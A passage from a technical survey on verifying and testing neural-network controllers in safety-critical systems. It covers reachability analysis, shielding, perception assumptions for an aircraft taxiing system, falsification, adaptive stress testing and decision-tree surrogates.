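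V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), maxᵤ min_w V(f(x, u, w), k + 1) ),

where k is the time step, f gives the next state and w is the disturbance. The calculation starts at the final step, where V equals ℓ, and works backward. K consists of the states whose value stays at zero or above however many steps the calculation covers.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 m. With no steps of lookahead, its value is the current gap, 5. With one step, the best action is to brake fully, which leaves a gap of 1 m at 6 m/s. With two steps, the gap is −1 m, so the state is no longer in K. With more steps, the value settles at 5 − 6.25 = −1.25. For this car, V equals d − v²/16, the gap that would remain after the best possible stop.

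No such formula exists for most systems, so a computer stores V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Wang and colleagues describe a car on a race track using five variables (two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate), which would need 10 billion points. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 variables if each joint's speed is included.

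Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Feng and colleagues report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 state variables. But errors in the approximation can put a doomed state into K. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value only as the error in the governing equation approaches zero everywhere. Its method trains the network toward an unsafe set larger than the true one, which treats some safe states as unsafe to avoid missing unsafe ones.

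Even an exact calculation of K is only correct for the model. If engineers assume the car can brake at 8 m/s² but the road allows only 4 m/s², K will include a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m, although that car needs 50 m to stop. They can treat poor grip as a disturbance and assume the worst case, but K shrinks as they add more disturbances, and it still doesn't account for any that nobody thought of.

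Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, performs a similar calculation on a finite model. Engineers divide the states into cells, record which cells each command can lead to, and mark the cells that break a safety rule. They then mark any cell in which every command might lead to a marked cell, and repeat this step until there are no more cells to mark. The permitted commands are those certain to keep the system in unmarked cells, and a program can use this list to override the controller while it runs. A cell that contains both safe and unsafe states must count as unsafe, like a mixed row of the braking table, and each added variable again multiplies the number of cells.

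An STPA table can supply the safety rule. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) translates each hazardous row into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If providing a command is hazardous in some context, the formula forbids the controller from sending it while that context holds. A row in which withholding the command is hazardous is harder to translate, because it could require the controller to send the command at every step while the context holds, or only once. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose "once". For the car, that would allow half a second of braking and then none, so an analyst would also need their separate formula for commands that stop too soon. The formulas forbid only what the rows forbid, whereas shielding also finds the states from which a violation is unavoidable.

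### What a perception network has to get right

In many systems, a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and a conventional controller issues commands based on that estimate. The equivalent of a hazardous command is then a wrong estimate, though only some wrong estimates are hazardous. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute which ones are, without analyzing the network.

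The example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. The controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The coarsest version of the model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings, which makes nine possible estimates.

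First, Păsăreanu and colleagues check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger comes from perception. They then proceed as follows:

1. They combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, leave out the camera and the network, and allow the estimates to take any value at any time. The combined model has an error state, which it enters when the aircraft breaks a safety limit.
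2. They hide all events except those that pass between this model and the perception system, which are the estimates and the aircraft's true positions.
3. They work backward from the error state. If a state leads to an error through a step that no estimate can influence, such as the aircraft's own movement, it becomes an error too.
4. They merge states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
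5. They add a harmless end state for the sequences that the controller and the aircraft never produce, so that the result does not restrict these.
6. They delete the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining diagram is the weakest assumption, meaning that it forbids no more than it has to. Its paths are the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it cannot depart from these paths.

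Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and heading right. The controller has to turn left, and three of the nine estimates make it do so. These are the correct estimate and two wrong but harmless ones, "right of centre, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The other six lead to an error. If the aircraft is right of centre but heading straight, going straight is also safe, so six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

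This standard differs from accuracy, as the TaxiNet data show. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused one position or heading with another. Their frequencies, multiplied together, imply that when the aircraft is left of centre and heading left, the network gets both values right only 31% of the time, but 97% of its estimates are acceptable. When the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, the network again gets both right 31% of the time, but only 74% of its estimates are acceptable. The two situations would score the same on an accuracy test, although dangerous estimates are about nine times as common in the second.

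An aircraft in operation does not know its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an assumption that refers to the estimates alone. It is small compared with the model of the controller and the aircraft:

| Possible estimates | States in the model | States in the assumption | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

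The assumption had two fewer states than the number of possible estimates in all seven versions tried. An engineer can read a seven-state diagram, and a program can check a network's outputs against a 301-state diagram in real time.

The guarantee is limited because, in the model, the aircraft starts at the centre and meets no disturbances. The estimates therefore determine the commands, and the commands determine the aircraft's position, so the assumption does not need to include the true position. A real aircraft in a crosswind would drift away from the calculated position. Adding wind to the model would make the assumption stricter, and Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that in some systems no sequence of estimates is sure to be safe, which leaves the assumption empty.

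A network will also eventually violate the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of a violation for two versions of TaxiNet, and for both it approaches 1 as taxiing continues, though more slowly for the more accurate version. The monitor aborts when a violation occurs, so the aircraft in the model remains safe but may not finish taxiing.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that handles continuous estimates, and applies it to a lane-keeping car and a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. The method fits simple linear formulas to a network's typical estimates, then computes the largest set around each typical value that keeps the vehicle safe. How often the network's outputs stay inside these sets is estimated statistically. In some conditions more than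 90% did, but in certain parts of the state space the match was poor.

### Hazards with no usable equation

All of these calculations need a model of the process and a definition of failure. Engineers have neither for a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets. Nobody has a practical equation for how the sweets slide inside a soft bag, although anyone can tell from a photograph whether they have spilled.

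Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace both missing parts with learned ones. They train a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe after an action. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A second network, trained on labelled images, supplies the margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has spilled. The rest is the reachability calculation from above, with z in place of x:

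V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] ),

where a is the action, z′ is the predicted next latent state and E is the average over the model's predictions. Because z has hundreds of numbers or more, they approximate V with reinforcement learning.

They first tried the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the true unsafe set on a grid. Working from images, the learned version wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. In another simulation, a robot arm lifted a block from between two others and knocked them over. The failure classifier flagged the failure at step 28, when the blocks were lying flat. The learned unsafe set already included the state at step 14, when they had only begun to tip.

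For the sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts with a real robot arm, including 150 deliberate spills. A poorly trained controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs. When they used the learned region to decide which of its actions to override, it spilled in 4, and three of those spills lost a single sweet. The region still worked for bags of a different colour but failed for two kinds of bag from another brand, which were stiffer and had contents of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

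The average in the formula is a problem for STPA, which assumes a worst-case environment. An action that usually works but occasionally flips a fried egg onto the table may still have an acceptable average value. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with the worst next state that the world model considers plausible. On a simulated car with random disturbances to its position, the averaging method marked 34% of the unsafe states as safe, while their method marked 7%. With a robot arm that served fried eggs from spatulas with different surfaces, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

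The method depends heavily on which latent states it counts as plausible. Without the check that excludes unrealistic ones, it found nearly every unsafe state of the simulated car but also labeled 76% of the safe states unsafe. It also cannot find a bad outcome that the world model never learned to represent.

World models can also predict outcomes that would not happen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a car that never entered a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the car in its predictions jumped to a safe place. A reachability calculation that relies on such predictions will mark the approach to the area as safe. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) likewise describes how errors in the world model carry over into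 the safety value.

Seo and colleagues treat any state in which the world model's predictions are highly uncertain as a failure. In a simulated task in which a robot pulls a block out of a stack, this cut the failure rate from 30% to 20% but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%. The unsafe region now includes uncertain states that may be harmless. It can still omit dangerous states, because the model's predictions can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low.

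The latent state, like a row of a context table, may be too coarse. Mootz and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid a block that was visible only to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. When they divided the latent states of an ordinary world model into 100 cells, both scenes of every pair fell into the same cell. In the training data, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with an unsafe one, so a rule with one answer per cell would have to forbid nearly every action.

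A separate network, trained only to predict safety, lowered that share to between 44% and 46%. Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on each model's latent state and set both classifiers to let through about 2% of the unsafe actions. The one using the ordinary world model rejected 30% of the safe actions, and the one using the separate network rejected 16%. These numbers come from a single maze, but the cause is general. Although the block was in the camera image throughout, the world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do well without encoding information about the block. A classifier that receives only the latent state cannot recover that information.

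## Testing the controller in chosen contexts and searching between them

Defining an unsafe region does not establish whether the controller ever issues the commands in it, so engineers run the controller, usually in a simulator, and check whether any pair of state and command falls inside the region. They cannot try every state, so they either pick the contexts in advance or let a program pick each new test based on the results so far.

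### Choosing what to vary

The context table is a natural place to start because each hazardous row describes a situation that a tester can set up. But a neural network may behave differently in different situations that fit the same row, so testers also have to vary the conditions within each row.

Senczyszyn and colleagues first divide the mission into subtasks. They suggest that analysts split the mission by time into phases, group states in which the network shows similar internal activity, or ask people who know the task. Phases are easy to name. Groups based on network activity may be closer to how the network divides the task, but analysts may be unable to describe them in words, and similar activity does not guarantee similar commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues used phases for their drone.

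They then vary the conditions within each subtask. These conditions include noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked view, motors that respond late, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to about 18 m/s. Wind is part of the true state x because it changes where a command takes the drone, whereas sensor noise changes only what the network receives.

Features irrelevant to the hazard, such as lighting, need their own tests. A tester can run the same scene once by day and once at night, and attribute any difference in the controller's commands to the lighting.

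Testers can also use the unsafe control actions (UCAs) to choose what to vary. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car drives backward, spins 180 degrees and continues forward. G-Maneuver outputs a schedule of five phases, each with a fixed command and a condition for moving on to the next. One UCA is switching phases too early or too late, so they varied the speed and the heading at which the car switches. Another is steering harder than the tires can grip, so they varied the weather.

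Their simulated grid had six variables:

- four kinds of weather
- four waiting times before the start
- four switching speeds
- three switching headings
- day or night
- three lengths of time for which the run continued after the maneuver

This makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 tests. As expected, the last two variables did not affect the maneuver. The controller succeeded in 16.8% of the tests by day and 17.0% at night. These tests did not involve perception, so lighting could not influence the controller, and the comparison checks the simulator rather than the controller. The same comparison would test a controller that steers from camera images.

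G-Maneuver succeeded in 195 tests, or 16.9%, compared with a reported 90.11% under its training conditions. The drop shows that the earlier figure did not carry over to other conditions. However, 16.9% is not an estimate of how often the controller would succeed on a road, because the total depends on how many points the testers put in the difficult parts of the grid. Switching speed and heading are settings in the controller's own schedule, and half of their twelve combinations never worked, so many of the tests were of versions that nobody would use. The best combination succeeded in 54 of 96 tests. No test succeeded when the maneuver began half a second after the simulator had placed the car, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those tests, the best combination succeeded in 54 of 72, or 75%.

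The grid is more useful for showing where the failures are. Turning further before the switch helped when the car reversed at 10 m/s but prevented success at 6 m/s. Testers who varied one setting at a time could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about both speed and turning.

The results also depended on how success was defined. The simulator's built-in score was based on the car's heading at the end of the run, and one combination ranked best on it, with 54.2%. However, the car did not finish the turn while the controller was active in any of that combination's tests. It typically reached only about 158 degrees under control, and in the runs scored as successes it coasted the rest of the way afterward.

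### The drone in the wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues divided their drone's delivery mission into three subtasks: takeoff and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, for which they list these UCAs:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | No obstacle avoidance when the drone approaches a critical obstacle | Too close to an obstacle |
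| Providing | Obstacle avoidance when there is no obstacle | No recovery from an excessive maneuver |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Obstacle avoidance too late to pass safely | Too close to an obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Obstacle avoidance too weak to keep a safe distance | Too close to an obstacle |

In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a target on the other side. The success rate fell as the wind increased:

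| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. For wider use, they propose training it further in wind, for 3 million time steps at each level, and penalizing it more for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to later work.

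The study shows the value of varying the context, because a test in calm air alone would have produced a perfect score and would not have revealed the problem with wind. The results also led directly to an operating limit and a change in training. It is much harder to support the conclusion that the drone is safe up to 4.5 m/s.

The main difficulty is how Senczyszyn and colleagues count success. Hazard H-1 occurs when the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation. This happened in the calm-air runs past a single tree, but they counted all 20 runs as successes because no loss followed. In STPA, a hazard counts even when no loss follows, so by the study's own definition the controller caused a hazard in the easiest condition tested. They do not report how many runs violated the minimum, so readers cannot calculate the rate of H-1 from the published figures.

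The UCAs are also hard to match to the network's behavior, because the network does not output an "obstacle avoidance" command. If the drone turns slightly near a tree and then clips it, an analyst could record the action as missing, late or too weak. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures in 9 m/s wind to the last UCA in the table, and explain that the drone's response was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. As written, that UCA covers only responses that are too weak. An unsafe region would avoid this judgment, because a program could check whether each state and command falls inside it.

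Finally, the choice of subtasks leaves gaps. The analysts found the three phases by examining successful flights, so they could not have found a phase that occurs only when something goes wrong, such as recovering from a violent maneuver. Yet failing to recover from one is among their three hazards. Starting every test from a prepared position may also hide failures, because on a real delivery the drone reaches the tree at whatever speed and heading the previous phase left it with.

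### What 20 runs can show

The evaluations that Senczyszyn and colleagues show use 20 runs each. Suppose the true probability of failure in a run is p, and the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 runs without a failure, the bound is 13.9%. With one failure in 20, as in the 4.5 m/s wind, the bound is the solution of

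(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05,

which is 21.6%. Even if success had included keeping the minimum separation, the tests at the edge of the supposedly safe range could not have ruled out a failure in every fifth flight. Seen from the other side, a drone that fails in 5% of its flights has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure. The difference between 55% and 40% in the two strongest winds comes down to three runs.

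Better bounds need many more tests:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply to each context separately. To show a failure rate below 1% at all five wind speeds, the testers would need 5 × 299 = 1,495 runs without a failure. Pooling the runs would only bound the average failure rate over the five speeds, which could be low even if the rate in strong wind was high. Each separate bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the five is too low could be as high as 25%.

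A bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If testers fly the drone past the same tree 299 times in a steady wind, they learn little about gusts or wider trees. If the simulator contains no randomness and every run starts from the same position, the 299 runs are identical and count as only one test.

Random testing is also a poor match for STPA, which assumes a worst-case environment. Suppose the drone always hits the tree when the wind comes from one narrow range of directions, and the wind comes from that range in 0.5% of test flights on average. The failure rate is then below 1%, and 299 runs would miss the problem about 22% of the time. In a worst-case analysis, that range of directions is a context in which the controller commits a UCA every time. Random tests find such contexts inefficiently, so engineers also use programs that search for failures.

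### Falsification

Falsification is a search for inputs that make a system break a formally stated requirement. The search has to distinguish runs that barely meet the requirement from runs that meet it easily, so it scores each run instead of only recording a pass or a fail. The score, called robustness, is positive if the system meets the requirement, negative if it does not, and close to zero near the limit.

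*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. With full throttle at first and then none, the simulated car reaches 119.6, so the robustness is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the robustness is −0.2 and the search has found a counterexample. In the previous section's example of a car approaching an obstacle, the robustness would be the smallest gap between the two during the run.

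The reachability calculation also uses that smallest gap, but it assumes the controller makes the best possible choices, whereas falsification runs the controller as it is. A counterexample therefore shows that the controller's behavior leads to a hazard, even if a better command late in the run could still have prevented it.

The programs differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Some alter the best inputs found so far, and others fit an approximate model of the whole system that runs faster, and search that first. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes *FalsifyAI*, which is designed for neural controllers. *FalsifyAI* prioritizes inputs that produce new patterns of activity in the network, then searches around the promising ones for lower robustness. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead has testers specify in advance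 which values they expect to be hardest, and tries those first. It builds on earlier methods that assume failures lie together in connected regions. If a network's failures are scattered in small pockets, finding one helps less in finding the next.

Developers of these tools compare them each year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The report names no winner because no tool was better than all the others.

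One test system is a neural network that holds a magnet at a chosen height. Under a version of the requirement that allows slightly larger errors, and so is harder to violate, random sampling found a violation in four of ten attempts. GLLMPro, a tool that asks a large language model to suggest inputs, found one in every attempt and needed 170 simulations on average.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also use a language model, and their tool matched or beat the best 2025 competitor on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every attempt. The model can infer from the word "throttle" how to make a car go fast, which a purely numerical search cannot do. This helps less when the signal names are not very informative. On the magnet's standard requirement, the tool succeeded in one of ten attempts with a limit of 100 simulations, while random sampling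 succeeded in all ten, averaging about 39 simulations.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification looks for any failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for a likely one, usually by training a second policy to disturb the system. At each step, this policy chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle. Its reward has three parts:

- During the run, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
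- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a reward of zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount that grows with how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest reward goes to the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. For example, two gusts with a probability of 0.1 each reduce the reward by 4.6 in total, while a single gust with a probability of 0.05 reduces it by 3.0. If both lead to a crash, the single gust gets the higher reward. The method was first used on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft.

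In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it to a ship with a collision-avoidance system. Their search policy steers two other ships, choosing up to five waypoints for each, with the goal of causing a collision. It needs no access to the avoidance system's internals, so it would work the same way on a neural network. They trained the policy with three algorithms, five times each, on 100 traffic situations. The policies from the three algorithms caused a collision in an average of 66.8, 65.2 and 51.8 of the situations.

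These numbers measure the strength of the search, not the danger at sea, where other ships seldom try to cause a collision. Sitorus and colleagues also replaced the probability of each disturbance with a penalty for abrupt changes of course and a reward for steering toward an interception. The resulting routes are fairly smooth, but they are not necessarily the most likely ones that end in a collision. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable, and the collision counts do not separate these from the rest. If the two attackers trap the ship in a state from which no controller could keep it safe, the collision is weak evidence against its avoidance system.

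The comparison between algorithms shows that a search can miss collisions. In one situation, the ship under test was much faster than the other two, and only a wide interception angle followed by a sharp turn led to a collision. The policy that was weakest on average found this collision, while the policies from the two generally stronger algorithms kept to straighter courses and missed it.

A trained search policy can also become outdated when the controller changes. Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, and the same policy's success rate dropped from 68% to 19%. After they trained the policy further on both versions, its success rate rose to 55%. The policy had originally learned to attack a ship that turned to starboard, so the drop to 19% is not evidence that turning to port is safer. A similar drop could easily occur when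 engineers retrain a neural controller and repeat an old search, and they might mistake the lower number of failures for an improvement in the controller.

*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two problems in testing controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Testers may rely on failures recorded during training that the final controller no longer produces, and a search that starts from known failures may simply find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the recorded cases with the final controller and counts only new failures.

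### Searching for the edge of the unsafe region

A list of failures does not show how far the unsafe region extends. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that searches for the edge of that region. The paper applies it to the object detector of a simulated self-driving car, which must stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead.

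The method does not run the detector. It makes up the detector's outputs and searches for combinations of a driving scenario and a set of outputs that lie near the edge. Seven values describe the scenario, including the weather, the time of day and the shape of the road. The outputs consist of up to two detected objects with 11 values each, such as the type of object and where it appears in the image. Together that makes 29 values, too many for a grid. MLCSHE therefore evolves scenarios and outputs as two separate populations:

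1. It creates ten random scenarios and ten random sets of outputs.
2. It combines members of the two populations, simulates each new combination and records whether the car came too close to the vehicle ahead.
3. It gives each combination a score for how near it seems to be to the edge.
4. It gives each scenario and each set of outputs the best score of any combination it has been part of.
5. From each population, it keeps the best member and up to two others that are sufficiently different, to be used as partners in the next round.
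6. It creates new members by selecting, mixing and randomly changing the existing ones, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its simulations.

At the end, it keeps the combinations that are close to the edge and sufficiently different from one another.

The score depends on a probability because neighboring combinations can have different outcomes. The simulator moves pedestrians at random, and other neural networks in the car may respond very differently to two similar detections. Since no clear boundary separates safe from unsafe combinations, Sharifi and colleagues choose a threshold, 10% in their experiments, and look for places where about that share of the nearby combinations is unsafe.

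MLCSHE estimates this share from the nearby combinations it has already simulated and calculates a 95% confidence interval. The score is the distance from the threshold to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. If 4 of 40 nearby combinations are unsafe, the estimated share equals the 10% threshold, but the interval runs from about 4% to 23%, so the score is 0.13/0.9, or roughly 0.145. If 40 of 400 are unsafe, the interval narrows to between 7% and 13%, and the score falls to 0.037. A low score therefore requires both a share near the threshold and enough simulations to be fairly sure of it.

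Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves complete combinations in a single population. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. The table gives the average number of distinct combinations found near the edge. Two combinations count as distinct if they differ by more than 20% of the largest possible distance.

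| Score must be below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found about three times as many as the genetic algorithm at the two looser limits. At the 0.05 limit, its lead is not significant at the study's own 0.01 level, and at the 0.03 limit only the genetic algorithm found anything. No method achieved a score below 0.01, which would take more than 4,000 simulations around a single point, over three times the budget for an entire run. The comparison may favor MLCSHE somewhat, because Sharifi and colleagues tuned its settings on two standard problems but took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature.

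The confidence intervals also call for some caution. They are calculated as if the nearby combinations were independent samples, but the search creates many of them by modifying earlier ones, so the combinations may cluster in one part of the neighborhood.

Because MLCSHE uses made-up detector outputs, its map of hazardous pairs still holds after engineers retrain the detector. The method for calculating acceptable estimates for the taxiing aircraft shares this advantage, but it analyzes a model completely, while MLCSHE samples from a simulator. However, MLCSHE's map may include outputs that no real detector would produce. To check whether a particular detector enters the unsafe region, engineers still have to run it and compare its outputs with the map.

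A 10% threshold also fits poorly with worst-case analysis. It counts an area as safe even if 5% of the combinations there are unsafe, although an STPA analyst would treat each of those unsafe combinations as hazardous. The boundary is more useful for deciding where to test further than where to stop testing.

### What a search result proves

A single counterexample shows that the controller can commit a UCA, at least in the simulator, however many other runs succeed. The engineers have the recorded state and command and can replay the run. They cannot determine from the counterexample alone how often the failure would occur in operation or what in the network caused it.

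How well the simulated failure predicts a real one depends on the simulator's accuracy. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, and it turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the average of 181.6 degrees for successful simulated runs. But the simulator also produced sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, which no tire can produce on asphalt, and the simulated car body leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. A simulated failure to complete the turn is therefore more believable than a simulated rollover, and the absence of simulated rollovers is weak evidence that the real car would not roll over.

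The check for failure can be wrong too. In the 2026 competition, the organizers could not confirm some counterexamples from the tool FalCAuN. Khandait and colleagues explain that FalCAuN evaluates signals only at intervals, so it can miss what happens in between.

A search that finds no counterexample proves much less than one that does. One system in the competition is a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, which must keep the pressure within a narrow range. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the best tool of 2025, FReaK, found a counterexample in all ten attempts, with an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools with reported results that year found a counterexample, so the 2026 results alone would make the controller look sound.

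Some tools also estimate how much of the input space violates the requirement. One, Part-X, found no counterexample to a requirement on the distance between cars driving in a line, and gave zero as the 95% upper bound on the violating share. Using the same fixed input format, two other tools each found counterexamples to that requirement in eight of ten attempts, and the organizers confirmed them. The violating share may be too small for Part-X to detect, but its size does not matter for a worst-case analysis.

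Chandra Shekar and colleagues had already run every test in their grid, so they could measure what a search missed. Their search program began at the corners of the grid, where they expected the most extreme behavior. Whenever two tests along an edge had different outcomes, it tested a point halfway between them. It then tried points in the middle and tested the neighbors of every success. After 631 of the 1,152 tests, it had found 181 of the 195 successes. The other 14 lay in two small regions surrounded by failures, and the program never tested any of them. For a better controller, such regions would be failures surrounded by successes, and the same kind of search could miss them.

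Engineers cannot use the runs from a search that found no failures in the formula that estimates a failure rate from failure-free tests, because the formula requires inputs drawn at random from the conditions of interest and a search chooses its inputs deliberately. A thousand searched runs without a failure may well be more reassuring than a thousand random ones, but they do not give a failure rate. A team that wants both a search and a failure rate has to set aside some of its simulations for random tests. Neither kind of test can rule out a hazardous command at the untested points between runs, which would take a proof covering every state in the region.

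## Approximating the controller with readable rules or mechanisms

Tests can show that a controller gave an unsafe command but not why, and a neural network has no readable control algorithm that would explain it. Researchers have tried to reconstruct one either by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network's behavior, or by tracing the calculations inside the network. Both methods give only a partial reconstruction, so what an analyst can conclude depends on where it is accurate.

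### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a command. A tree for the car approaching an obstacle might first test whether the gap is under 20 m, then whether the speed is over 12 m/s. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, much like a row of a context table.

The method that most later work builds on or compares itself with is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It needs the trained network π and an estimate, Q(x, u), of the total reward that follows if the controller gives command u in state x and the network takes over again afterward. It works as follows:

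1. Run the network several times and record the states it visits, along with its command in each.
2. Give every recorded state the weight w(x) = Q(x, π(x)) − minᵤ Q(x, u), which is the reward lost if the worst possible command replaces the network's.
3. Draw a training set from the recorded states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to the training set. A standard algorithm tries different cutoffs for each variable, keeps the question that best separates the commands, and repeats this on both sides.
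5. Let the tree control the system, record the states it visits, and label each with the command the network would have given. Add these to the collection and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 5 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead to states the network would never have reached. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover from those states.

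The weights in step 2 focus the tree's limited number of questions on the states where the choice of command matters most. Suppose the network's command on an empty road is worth 100 points and the worst command 99, while close to an obstacle the two are worth 90 and 0. The weights are 1 and 90, so the state near the obstacle is 90 times as likely to enter the training set. However, the weights come from the reward, so a hazardous state gets a large weight only if the reward reflects the hazard. An analyst who has computed the safety value from the reachability calculation could base the weights on that instead.

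The last step is to measure fidelity, the share of states in a separate test set for which the tree and the network give the same command. If the command is a quantity, such as a braking level, the engineers have to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement.

### Size, inputs and purpose

Bastani and colleagues judged their trees mainly by reward. In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final commands) matched the network's perfect score. Without the weights, matching it took 7,967 nodes. A tree with one question and two commands was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

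A computer can quickly check a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, but a person cannot follow one that large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER, even though VIPER's rules are always available to read. A smaller tree is easier to follow, but according to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), one that imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because it makes poor use of its few decision nodes.

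Newer methods still face this trade-off. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a successor to VIPER that combines several trees achieves higher fidelity and reward, although several trees are harder to read than one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree and has a language model use it to explain the policy. The explanation is easier to read than the tree but can be no more accurate.

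A tree's inputs limit it as much as its size does. The Pong network works from images of the screen, while the tree receives the ball's position and speed and the paddle's movement. If the network responded to something else in the image, no tree with these inputs could reproduce that response. Similarly, a tree that receives only the train's motion and position cannot show that a door controller behaves differently at night.

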